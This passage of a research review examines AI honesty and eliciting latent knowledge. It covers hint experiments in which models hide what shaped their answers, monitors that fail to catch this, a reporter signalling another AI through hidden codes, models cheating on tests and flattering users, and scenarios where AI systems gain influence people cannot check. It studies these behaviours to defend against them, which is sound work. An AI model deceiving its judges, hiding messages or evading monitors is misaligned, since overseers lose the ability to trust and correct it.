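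Some of these answers may have matched the user's by chance. Each topic had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's, averaged over all the models. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm position without the signs, which excludes models that already held a firm view. But a model that ignored an email and happened to agree with the user would still count as secretly tailoring its answer. This could explain part of the gap if models ignore tool results more often than messages.

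Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points, widening it for some models and narrowing it for others. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap on seven models, in some cases by making them less open about user messages, and widened it on four. These results point more to omission, and to habits about what belongs in written reasoning, than to strategy, because a model that was calculating what its judge would like to read would probably have reacted more strongly to being told about the monitoring.

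Omission is still a problem for anyone using the reasoning to supervise a model. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers in transcripts from the largest model in each of eight families. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it would rate the tailored one higher about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added less than 2 points when the signs came from the user and gave no detectable benefit when they came from a tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) also reports that written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

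Models can give misleading reasoning even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might argue plausibly that one river is longer than another, then argue just as plausibly for the reverse when somebody swaps the names in the question. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something neither mentions, such as a preference for answering "yes", may have decided both answers. Reasoning models did better than others but weren't entirely faithful. The contradictions don't show whether a model could have reported the real cause.

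### Where honesty carries over

Some evidence favours the optimists. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Those answers included mistakes, so if GPT-4 had learned only to predict what the weaker model would say, it would have done no better than that model. It did better, though not as well as it could when trained on correct answers. Its answers were therefore based, at least in part, on its own information about what was true rather than on what the weaker model would have said. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

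Christiano's worry about French applies to both. People had written a lot about these subjects, and the models had trained on much of it, so they may have needed little further training to give the right answers. No one had rewarded the models for convincing a judge who was wrong in predictable ways, except through the weak model's own errors.

Training against deception can also make models more honest in situations the training didn't cover. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested methods for making models more honest across a varied set of situations in which models lie, meaning that they say things they believe are false. The best methods were further training on general examples of not deceiving people and prompts that encourage honesty. General training wouldn't have helped if honesty had to be taught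 separately for each kind of lie. But the researchers had to know which statements were lies to score the methods, so the result is weaker evidence about honesty on facts that nobody can check.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models often behave in ways that look dishonest without any coherent motive to deceive. It suggests that current training may not supply the signal that would turn this behaviour into general dishonesty. Hint tests are broadly consistent with this, since models that disclose a stolen answer key but omit a useful clue don't seem to be following a plan. The paper's argument is less reassuring about the instrumental policy, which needs no motive to deceive.

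An honest model can also get an answer wrong because its knowledge is unreliable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, then varied the wording, format, context and language of each question. One model placed the Mexican municipality of Acolman in Mexico, then in Pakistan when the researchers changed how they asked, although no judge would have preferred that answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on items it had first answered correctly, got 83.8% of the altered questions right if its internal representation of the item stayed fairly constant and 66.3% if it didn't. Anyone who runs Christiano's French experiment will therefore need to ask about the tone of each sentence in several ways before treating a wrong answer as dishonest.

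## When does inaccessible information become dangerous?

A model that misreports the tone of a French sentence does little harm. Christiano expects inaccessible information to become a safety problem when three conditions hold together:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't choose between plans by looking only at the consequences they can check.
2. Inaccessible information is a competitive advantage, so anyone who is blind to it loses out to those who can use it.
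3. Some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, for example because they are pursuing a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

If only the first two conditions held, people would get less from AI than they could, which Christiano calls a missed opportunity rather than a risk. Under the third condition, there are also rivals that can use the information people can't.

### Strategy-stealing

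Suppose an AI has a plan, A, for turning as much of the world as possible into paperclips, a standard example of a goal that nobody shares. Most of the plan has little to do with paperclips, because the AI has to earn money, develop technology and protect what it owns. People with an equally capable AI could follow a plan A\* that has the same steps but leaves them with the proceeds. If every A has such an A\*, and A\* takes no more resources in the short term, then people can use AI to compete as well as any AI that competes against them. Christiano calls this strategy-stealing, after a game theory argument about games in which one player can always use the other's winning strategy.

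He had examined the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which begins with a world where unaligned AI (AI that isn't trying to do what people want) controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose the people form 99 groups, and each group is as skilled as the AI at gaining influence. The situation is then symmetrical, so all 100 competitors should do equally well on average, and people would keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

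The symmetry fails if people use their resources less well. Suppose the AI doubles its resources every year while people, who can't tell which of their plans are working, increase theirs by only 50%. The AI catches up in about 16 years. If the growth rates were 10% and 9% instead, catching up would take about 500 years.

Inaccessible information puts people at a disadvantage because they have to recognise A\* before they can adopt it. The fact that A leads to more paperclips may be accessible, since anyone can count paperclips, but whether A\* leads to human flourishing may not be. People would then have to find a way to get that information, or make sure that nobody acts on facts like the one about paperclips.

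Christiano wants AI to help people stay safe and acquire flexible influence, meaning resources they can put to whatever use they later decide on. To use strategy-stealing, they would then need to ask only which plan would put them in a good position next year, rather than foresee the whole future. That question is easier, but they still can't check the answer. Christiano points out that it depends on which technologies will turn out to be valuable, what the political situation really is, and whether somebody is manipulating them or their surroundings.

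Strategy-stealing can also fail when both sides have all the information. One critic illustrated this with a game between two players, whom we can call Cautious and Reckless. Cautious assigns a value of 3 to her own victory, 2 to her rival's and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. Reckless assigns 3 to his own victory and 0 to everything else. Cautious moves first. She can surrender, pass, or take a gamble that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If she passes, Reckless has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

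Reckless would gamble, because he expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from gambling and 1.5 from passing. So passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to Cautious. Gambling is worth 1.8 to her and surrendering 2, so she surrenders. She had the same moves as Reckless but couldn't profitably copy his willingness to risk disaster. A defender of strategy-stealing replied that once alignment is solved, competition over long-run resources is mostly a contest for a fixed total, where this problem doesn't arise. The critic disagreed because wars can destroy resources.

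Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes two ways that good values may put a competitor at a disadvantage. First, it may be harder to get an AI to pursue goodness than something measurable, such as clicks. Second, the values themselves may be a burden, because someone who refuses to lie, or who has to protect fragile human bodies, has fewer options than a rival who doesn't care. Inaccessible information is part of the first problem, so even a complete solution to it would leave the second.

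### Would checkable goals be good enough?

If Alice cared only about how long she lived, and her life expectancy were accessible, she could ask an AI which actions would raise it most and then take them. Christiano doubts that any accessible quantity captures everything people care about. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy on camera. They care about what happens inside minds, and perhaps inside computers, and in places and times too distant to check. They also want to reach correct moral conclusions, not just believe they have.

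People clearly care about such things, but they may be able to get by with checkable substitutes. Officials can measure infant mortality, for example, and use it to help judge whether a country's clinics, water and food supply are working. The measure is useful partly because the easiest way to lower it is usually to keep more infants alive. But an official who falsified death certificates could lower the recorded figure without saving anyone.

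More capable AI makes this kind of failure more likely, because a system that searches widely for ways to improve a number will find more ways that improve nothing else. Christiano expects the indicators people can see to be manipulated often if a lot is happening that they can't see. The first condition is therefore strongest when the third also holds, and weakest when no system is trying to influence the indicators.

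### A company run by A/B tests

To argue for the second condition, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that does better on a chosen measure. He expects this company to use up every resource it can't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, its research would stall, nobody would want to work there, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

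Suppose the company hides the "cancel subscription" button from half its customers for two weeks. Fewer of them cancel, so the change passes the test. Their annoyance doesn't appear in the results and may take two years to show up as lost business. By then hundreds of other changes have passed similar tests, and nobody can tell which ones caused the loss.

Christiano worries that people who can ask AI only about accessible quantities will lose to systems that take everything into account, just as this company would lose to a normal one. He chose business as a hard case for his argument because society tries particularly hard to make business measurable. Somebody still has to judge what a patent is worth, what a contract really commits the company to, and which relationships will matter later. He thinks inaccessible information is even more important in biology, cybersecurity, finance and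 social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or secrets).

Money is easy to count, but a company can't always rely on it as a measure of success, because a bank statement may not show who really controls the money. A company can also accept a gain it can check in exchange for harm it can't, for instance by leaking important information or alienating an ally. Competitors can encourage such bad trades by hiding the harm.

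OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway on 25 April, then withdrew it three days later because the model was excessively agreeable, admitting that it had made "the wrong call" (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

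The case supports the claim that good results on every available measure can hide something important. It doesn't show that the hidden fact was inaccessible, since OpenAI recognised the problem within days. OpenAI also didn't lose its business to a more perceptive competitor.

The testers also complicate Christiano's comparison. They couldn't point to a measurement, but their intuition was right, and a company can choose to trust such intuitions. A normal company beats the A/B-test company because it uses its employees' judgement as well as its metrics, and people competing with AI would have that judgement too. The second condition therefore holds only if AI systems know things that people can neither check nor sense, and those things matter enough to decide the competition. That seems likely for systems that understand a business or a cell much better than any person does, but much less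 likely for systems at about human level.

### Why any long-term goal will do

Knowing more than people doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous. Christiano's third condition is that AI systems use inaccessible information to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing. He thinks this becomes possible if at least one long-term goal that benefits from influence is accessible.

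Such a goal could become accessible through transfer, when a model trained on checkable facts also gets other facts right. For example, a model trained to predict total reward over the next 50 minutes might also predict it over the next 50 years. If it doesn't, it may still predict some other long-range quantity that is easy to express in its internal representation, even if nobody chose that quantity or can name it.

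People need one particular quantity, how well a plan serves their flourishing, to be accessible, but it is dangerous if even one of the many other possible goals is accessible. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 long-term goals, including human flourishing, and that each independently has a 1% chance of becoming accessible. Then there is a 1% chance that human flourishing becomes accessible, and a chance of 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%, that at least one of the other 99 goals does.

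The argument relies heavily on the independence assumption. Predictions over 50 years might fail for every goal at once, because small errors accumulate whatever the model is predicting, and then the asymmetry would disappear. Developers can also put far more effort into making flourishing accessible than into any other goal. Even when a goal is accessible, somebody still has to build an AI that pursues it, deliberately or by accident, and Christiano leaves both possibilities for a longer discussion.

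In the exchange about transfer, Hubinger described one way competition could select such systems. If many people train AIs on whatever they can check and hope the rest transfers, the ones whose goals happen to transfer correctly will do best. Human values are probably less likely to transfer than most goals an AI might have, so people who support human values would have little reason to join in.

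Christiano thinks the best reason to expect models not to plan intelligently over long periods is that they lack the knowledge and ability. This reason weakens as models improve. He thinks a model that is able to plan will probably use that ability somehow in situations far from its training. The experiments on whether models admit to following hints provide little evidence about this, because they tested single answers rather than plans.

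The third condition may also be stricter than necessary. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano had already described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. This catastrophe can begin with systems doing what their owners trained them to do. An economy full of companies like the one run by A/B tests could do a lot of damage even if none of their AI systems had a long-term goal.

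### Shah's and Kosoy's replies

Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the important question was which goal an AI's reasoning serves. He often pictures alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. That assumes human reasoning still works well beyond what anyone has checked, and Shah thought AI reasoning probably would too. If so, good reasoning will carry over to unchecked questions whether the AI's goal is to help people or to make paperclips, and the paperclip AI has no special advantage. The main danger is then that the AI applies its reasoning to the wrong goal. Preventing this is called intent alignment, which Christiano defined in an interview with Filan as getting an AI to try to do what its user wants.

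Shah's view makes the asymmetry less worrying, because an AI that was really trying to help could use its own knowledge of which plans were good, and its users wouldn't have to check every plan. But they would have to know that it was trying to help, and an AI's goal seems to be inaccessible in much the same way as Alice's thoughts. Developers can check what the AI does in training, but an AI with a different goal might do the same things there. So Shah's reply reduces the number of inaccessible facts that people need, perhaps to just the AI's goal.

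Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was more pessimistic. She noted that some proposals for safe AI use an accessible substitute for what people really want to know, such as what a person would conclude after thinking for a certain time. Even if nothing exploits the gap between the two, the substitution puts the safer AI at a disadvantage. It pursues human goals using only what that person would think of, while the paperclip AI can use everything it knows to make paperclips.

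Christiano hoped that a way to unlock inaccessible information would remove this disadvantage. Kosoy thought there was probably an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance, so any such method would either open another line of attack or make the system less capable in some other way. She offered this as a judgement and did not claim to have proved it. Judging by the growth figures above, the size of the disadvantage seems to matter as much as its existence, because people could tolerate a 1% disadvantage for a long time.

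Kosoy hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman AIs were in use and no unaligned AI was powerful enough to transform the world, so that people would have time to build defences. This wouldn't require safe AI to win an open competition. Carlsmith similarly describes limiting competition as the classic answer when good values are at a disadvantage. Either approach requires someone to keep dangerous systems out, and they can only do that if they can tell which systems are dangerous.

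### Aiming for the ability to reach many goals

One commenter on Christiano's post thought part of the problem might be fairly easy, because an AI that doesn't know what Alice ultimately wants could still try to leave her able to achieve many different things. If she is in a good position to paint houses blue, she is probably also in a good position to pursue her real goals, since both take money, time and freedom.

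To put this more exactly, let *V*₍g₎(*s*) be the best result Alice could achieve on goal *g*, starting from situation *s*, if she tried. For *n* possible goals, her average ability is

*P*(*s*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *V*₍g₎(*s*).

Suppose Alice's goal might be studying medicine, travelling or painting houses, and we score how well she could achieve each from 0 to 1. With her savings intact, she could score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. If a bad investment would reduce these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.4, the AI has a reason to avoid it even without knowing which goal is hers. The measure also counts losses that might not appear on a bank statement, such as the loss of an ally who would have helped her with all three goals.

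The commenter conceded that Alice's average ability is also inaccessible, though less so than her true values. It depends on how well she could do at things she will never attempt, which nobody can observe.

Christiano agreed that a way to measure average ability would be progress, but he thought it would leave out safety and the integrity of people's deliberation. If an AI talked Alice into wanting something she would once have found repellent, she might have just as much money and freedom as before, so her score wouldn't fall. The measure also depends on which goals go into the average. Christiano expected that AIs built to raise average ability would work on AI safety only in the form useful for those goals, even if the version people needed were very easy. His larger question was how to get access to average ability at all, and whether that would be easier than the original problem.

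### How soon and how badly

Christiano doesn't claim to know when inaccessible information will start to matter. AI systems might not build up much important inaccessible knowledge, because people may be able to justify most interesting conclusions by explicit reasoning, or because checkable substitutes may remain good enough. He was "pretty skeptical" that this would last, but unsure how bad the problem would get and how early. He thinks there is a real problem once all three conditions hold, though its size would still be uncertain.

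In the 2021 interview with Filan, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. He put the loss close to 100% if people failed as completely as possible. The estimate covers misaligned AI in general and doesn't separate out the loss that would come from inaccessible information.

He did describe a failure that centers on people's ignorance. They delegate more and more work to AI systems and have less and less idea what is going on. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives subordinates instructions that never seem to lead to anything. She doesn't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is happening, and can't hold anyone accountable. By the time people were sure things were going badly, the AI systems doing most of the work might be able to stop them from changing course.

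## Can training be changed so that honesty is the easier policy to learn?

A developer who can't check a model's answers can still try to change its training so that it learns the intended policy more easily than the instrumental one. In 2020 Christiano listed several ideas for doing this but had doubts about all of them.

One idea is to start with a model too weak to predict its judge well, since it may simply report what its world model contains. Christiano saw a gap between giving an answer because the model represents it as true and giving it because it will earn a reward. Training changes a model in small steps, so a model that starts honest might never cross that gap. He found this idea brittle, and observed that people tend to be optimistic about such approaches before anyone can test them. He had more hope for using each version of a model to help check the next one's behaviour.

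Entrants to a 2022 prize competition run by the Alignment Research Center turned the idea into a training method. They proposed building a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter (the part that answers questions). Training would favour a reporter that differs little from the previous one, even if its full description is long. If, for example, adapting the honest translation rules to the next predictor always takes 50 bits and switching to the instrumental policy takes 100, training would favour the honest reporter at every stage.

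The method fails if a predictor starts making predictions in a second way. The Alice model might at first represent her moods and intentions, then begin to simulate her neurons as well. An honest reporter would then need thousands of bits of new rules to describe neurons in words, while the instrumental policy would still need 100. The Alignment Research Center expected the resulting reporter to answer honestly about some facts and strategically about others, depending on how the model represents them.

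Christiano also considered questioning two models that can't communicate, as police do with suspects, and rewarding them only if their stories match. The truth may be the easiest story for them to agree on, since each can find it in its own world model. He thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work. One weakness is that both models can also predict the judge, so they could agree on whatever she would believe. Prize entrants similarly suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest. That helps only if some reporters are already honest. If training favours the instrumental policy, most will agree on the judge's view.

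The instrumental policy requires a model to know how its trainers will score it, so a developer might try to keep the model ignorant of its training. Christiano called this "security by obscurity" and expected it to break down over time. He would rather rely on randomness that the model can't see, or on a smarter system that it can't simulate. For example, after the model has answered, developers could randomly choose which answers to investigate. A false answer would then risk being caught if an investigation could settle the question.

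### A translation that pays for itself

In 2021 Christiano proposed a more detailed, three-step method. It addresses his two main reasons for expecting the instrumental policy: that policy may have the shorter description, and it copies the judge's mistakes. In his example, a model receives several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People who have seen the later footage supply the training answers.

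The model has two outputs, called heads, that share one world model. The instrumental head predicts what a person would answer, and the intended head translates the world model into words. The intended head is longer because it has to specify what the words mean. But a world model that can predict people's answers already contains a good deal of information about how they use words, so a model with an intended head stores much of that information twice. Christiano's first step tries to remove this duplication.

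If a language had only one word, "blackmail", and people might use it in any of eight ways, it would take three bits to specify one of them. The developer would first use three bits to fix a translation rule for the intended head. She would then fill in the world model's description of people, accepting only descriptions in which people answer the training questions as the intended head does. Only one of the eight uses would meet that condition, so she wouldn't need another three bits to specify how people use the word, and the translation rule would add nothing to the total number of bits.

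Christiano's own illustration has a world model of a trillion bits, an instrumental head of 1,000 and an intended head of 10,000.

| What the model contains | Bits on top of the world model |
|---|---|
| Instrumental head only | 1,000 |
| Intended head only | 10,000 |
| Both heads, free to disagree | 11,000 |
| Both heads, which must agree on the training questions | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |

The saving in the last row depends on the training questions being so varied that only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of people would answer them all correctly. Nobody could find such a description by trying descriptions at random. Christiano was fairly optimistic that ordinary training could approximate the search by alternately adjusting two sets of parameters.

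He was less sure that training would satisfy the condition in the right way, because it could make the heads agree by simplifying the world until every question had a simple answer. He also recognised that training can always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. The developer can therefore at best recover the bits used to specify the intended head, which leaves the two policies tied.

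### Breaking the tie

To break the tie, Christiano's second step uses two ways of labelling the training questions. In the simple process, a person answers from what she sees. In the complex process, developers work out the best answer they can using extra footage, other people's answers and computer records, perhaps with help from AI systems. They put questions that the simple process answers correctly into a small dataset. A larger dataset contains all of these plus perhaps 10% more, where the complex process revealed a mistake in the simple process's answer.

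The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but training scores the first head, the one people will eventually use, on the large dataset. A first head that predicts the simple process therefore fails on the added questions, while one that predicts the complex process gets them all right. Christiano assumed the complex process would take 2,000 bits to predict, twice as many as the simple one, and compared the possible pairs of heads.

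| First head | Second head | Bits on top of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Honest | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000, minus what agreement saves |
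| Predicts simple process | Any | Does not fit the large dataset |

The pair that needs the fewest bits has an honest first head, provided that agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits in the second-last row. But its lead over the other pairs comes entirely from the number of bits assumed for predicting the complex process. Christiano described the assumptions as "somewhat-heroic". His best reason for them was that the complex process would use AI systems as large as the model itself, which the model couldn't easily simulate. But he worried that predicting the simple process might need equally complicated tricks.

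So this step leaves the instrumental policy possible, but it uses a better-informed judge and tries to make that judge's decisions take a lot of computation to predict.

The third step deals with mistakes in the labels, since even a small advantage for the instrumental policy will decide which policy the model learns if the dataset is large enough. Suppose someone counting the chairs in a room misses one that is partly hidden, and nobody spots it on the video either. If the model hasn't detected the chair, the mistake does little harm, because an honest model would give the same wrong number. But if the model has detected the chair, training penalises it for reporting the right number.

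Christiano therefore wanted people to compare pairs of answers and give a verdict only when one was clearly worse. A judge who wasn't sure about the chair would leave that comparison out of the training data. She could also ask the model how she might have gone wrong, and withhold her verdict if its explanation was plausible, even if she didn't accept it.

A model could exploit this by inventing elaborate reasons why its judge is mistaken. Training would not penalise plausible stories, but it would not reward them more than the truth either, so Christiano relied on the first two steps to favour honesty. One commenter raised a different problem. People can be confident about how many chairs are in a room, but they are much less confident about which of two answers to "How should I go about designing a chair?" is better. A model trained only on clear cases might learn which statements are true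 without learning which of them a questioner needs.

Christiano himself thought it unlikely that many of the details would hold up over the long term.

### Hubinger's attacks

Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and described its faults in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He used a simplified model that deduces statements from its world model and turns them into answers. An honest head translates the question into the model's internal language and looks up the answer, while a mimicking head treats the question as a string of characters and searches for a statement about how a person would reply.

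He first asked whether the problem was real. An honest head might be able to reuse what the world model already contains about language. It would then need few extra bits, and the two-headed method might be unnecessary. He thought this very plausible, but gave two cases where this reuse would fail. If the world model simulates people neuron by neuron, it contains no convenient mapping from words to meanings for the head to reuse. If it represents people's reasoning along with their biases, the simplest way to reuse it would copy the biases too.

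Hubinger's most damaging objection to the original proposal is that a model could use the requirement that its two heads agree for something other than translation. The requirement saves bits by excluding world models that fail it. A model could set up its outputs to agree only if its world model correctly predicts one part of each training video from another. Very few world models pass that test, so the model could save a large share of the trillion bits needed to specify its world model. Training would favor this model, which answers questions by mimicking people, over one with an honest head that saves 10,000 bits.

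To prevent this, Hubinger considered requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition would carry no information about the training videos. But honest answers should differ from people's answers when people are wrong. The revised condition therefore applies only to questions that the people in the world model could understand. This introduces a fault he called "rocks for brains". The bits saved can't exceed the length of the simplest description of people that meets the condition. If those people understand nothing, the condition never applies, so a very short description of them meets it. The condition then saves almost no bits to offset those the translation needs. Hubinger considered this fault basically fatal to the revised version.

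Other attacks reduce the savings without eliminating them. A model could describe people who never choose to live for a million years, so it wouldn't have to represent what they would do if they did. No training video would contradict it. A model could also impose some other useful condition on its world model, such as logical consistency. If that condition already determines part of how people use language, agreement between the heads saves too few bits to offset those needed for translation. The developer also has to specify which parts of the model to fill in first, which may take many bits.

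Several readers asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical, which would make the method pointless. The reply was that the first stage can set two different ways of answering but leave out the description of people. The second stage then has to supply a description of people whose answers match the honest ones. One reader accepted that this was possible but still didn't find the claimed saving intuitive.

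Hubinger hoped to avoid the "rocks for brains" problem by requiring agreement only on basic facts about the world, if developers could specify those facts without referring to people. He remained optimistic about the general approach because researchers had tried only a small fraction of the possible ways to train a model.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues made the problem more concrete in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond using machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. The AI chooses actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Those actions could keep thieves out, or they could replace the diamond with a fake.

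The developers add a reporter to ask whether the diamond is really there. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net (a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others) and that people reason with a different one. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, it might check what the predictor expects at every point in space and report where the diamond is. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, runs the person's reasoning on them, and reports what the person would conclude.

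Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible predictor and a dishonest reporter that would pass the training. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method which worked on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

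In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage herself. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that predicts what this observer would say gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

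The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an observer patient enough to check for all 100 flaws. This reporter agrees with the operator every time, but it still misses tampering that nobody would think of. The new training data rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a better observer.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

Both reporters fit even the better data equally well, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for regularisers, which are additions to the training score that favour one policy over another when both fit the data. One penalises a reporter if it works with many different predictors. The human simulator needs only footage, so it should work with any predictor that outputs footage, while a direct translator should work only with the predictor whose variables it translates. The breaker defeats this penalty with a human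 simulator that first checks whether it is connected to the original predictor and gives inconsistent answers if it isn't. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* points out that the method resembles Christiano's two-headed algorithm.

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples the Center had already listed, and the Center had a further counterexample to each family of winning proposals. Most entrants explored approaches that its researchers had also considered.

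The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for helping another AI. The second AI might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, or to defend the vault's sensors. An accurate account of what is happening should help it more than an account of what someone fooled by a faked video would believe.

But the reporter could send the second AI a hidden code, for example by using "Yes, it's there" to mean one thing and "It's there, yes" to mean another. If the developers allow only "yes" or "no", the reporter can still put its code into answers that people can't check, such as whether something is happening on the far side of the moon. Twenty such answers could encode any of about a million messages. Developers could exclude questions about the moon, but they need to ask whether somebody has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use that answer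 in its code too.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a penalty for large changes in the answer when the predictor's state has changed only slightly. For example, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time then halves with each attempt until the tenth is too quick for the camera to record. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", though almost nothing in the room has changed, so the penalty would favour honesty.

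That works only if small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world. A predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

Other winners proposed hiding information about people from the reporter. They would compress the predictor's state before the reporter received it, keeping enough to answer questions but removing whatever would help predict what a person watching the footage would believe. However, the compressor could simulate the person itself and pass on only what they would believe, which takes fewer bits than the truth because it leaves out everything people wouldn't notice. The Alignment Research Center did not know whether any real system could do this, since the most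 obvious way requires listing every possible world, and it accepted that compression makes it harder for a reporter to be dishonest. Hiding information is therefore more promising than the counterexample alone suggests. It is less promising if the developer tries to keep information about people out of the predictor itself, because a model needs that information to predict what Alice will say.

### Asking for an ideal judge

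Other entrants wanted to train a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extend the pattern and report the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might instead learn to predict a judge who was better than any in training but could still be fooled. Developers could label each verdict with the quality of the judge, so the model had to learn how verdicts depend on the label. But it would then have to guess the meaning of any label that wasn't in its training data.

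*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tests a method of this sort. Each training example includes a description of whoever is judging it, and after training the developers describe a better judge instead. In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write about politics, using responses with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. During training, each response's label named its slant. In the final test, the label read "UNBIASED". As controls, the researchers trained one version without labels and another with shuffled labels.

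In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* measures how suggestible the judge is. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the final test, the label described a judge with zero suggestibility.

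| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the results with shuffled labels show that adding text to the prompt was not enough. In the political experiment, correct labels undid just under half of the damage from training on slanted responses. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote those responses, so it may have favoured a familiar style. The arithmetic results varied a great deal. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

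The arithmetic test was also easier than the problem it represents. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model got more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. Some of the judges in training therefore rewarded the truth, and the model only had to continue that pattern. But no judge in training could reliably reward the truth about Alice's thoughts over a convincing falsehood.

The method depends on something close to the instrumental policy, because the model learns to give each judge the answers that judge rewards. It produces honest answers if the model takes an "ideal judge" to be one who knows the truth, but fails if the model answers as its developers imagine an ideal judge would, because the imagined judge shares the developers' mistakes. The arithmetic experiment couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the developers and an ideal judge agree about one-digit sums.

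### A separate reward for owning up

Training may also cause dishonesty by giving a model something to cover up. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) warns that badly designed rewards can inadvertently teach models to misrepresent what they have done. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 Thinking to give a second output, called a confession. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains that the model reports, on request, whether its latest response broke any instructions or policies.

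*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* rewards a model's confession separately from its main answer. Suppose a programming model earns a point by cheating on its tests. If it admits this in its confession, it keeps the point and can earn another for honesty. With a single combined reward, it might have lost the first point by admitting that it cheated.

A judge still has to decide whether the confession is honest. If she accepts every true admission and 30% of false denials, a true admission earns one point and a false denial earns 0.3 on average. If she can't detect false denials at all, both earn one point and the policies tie again. She might also accept false admissions, which would reward the model for confessing to things it hadn't done. The separate reward removes the incentive to protect the main answer, but the instrumental policy can still give whatever confession the judge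 will accept.

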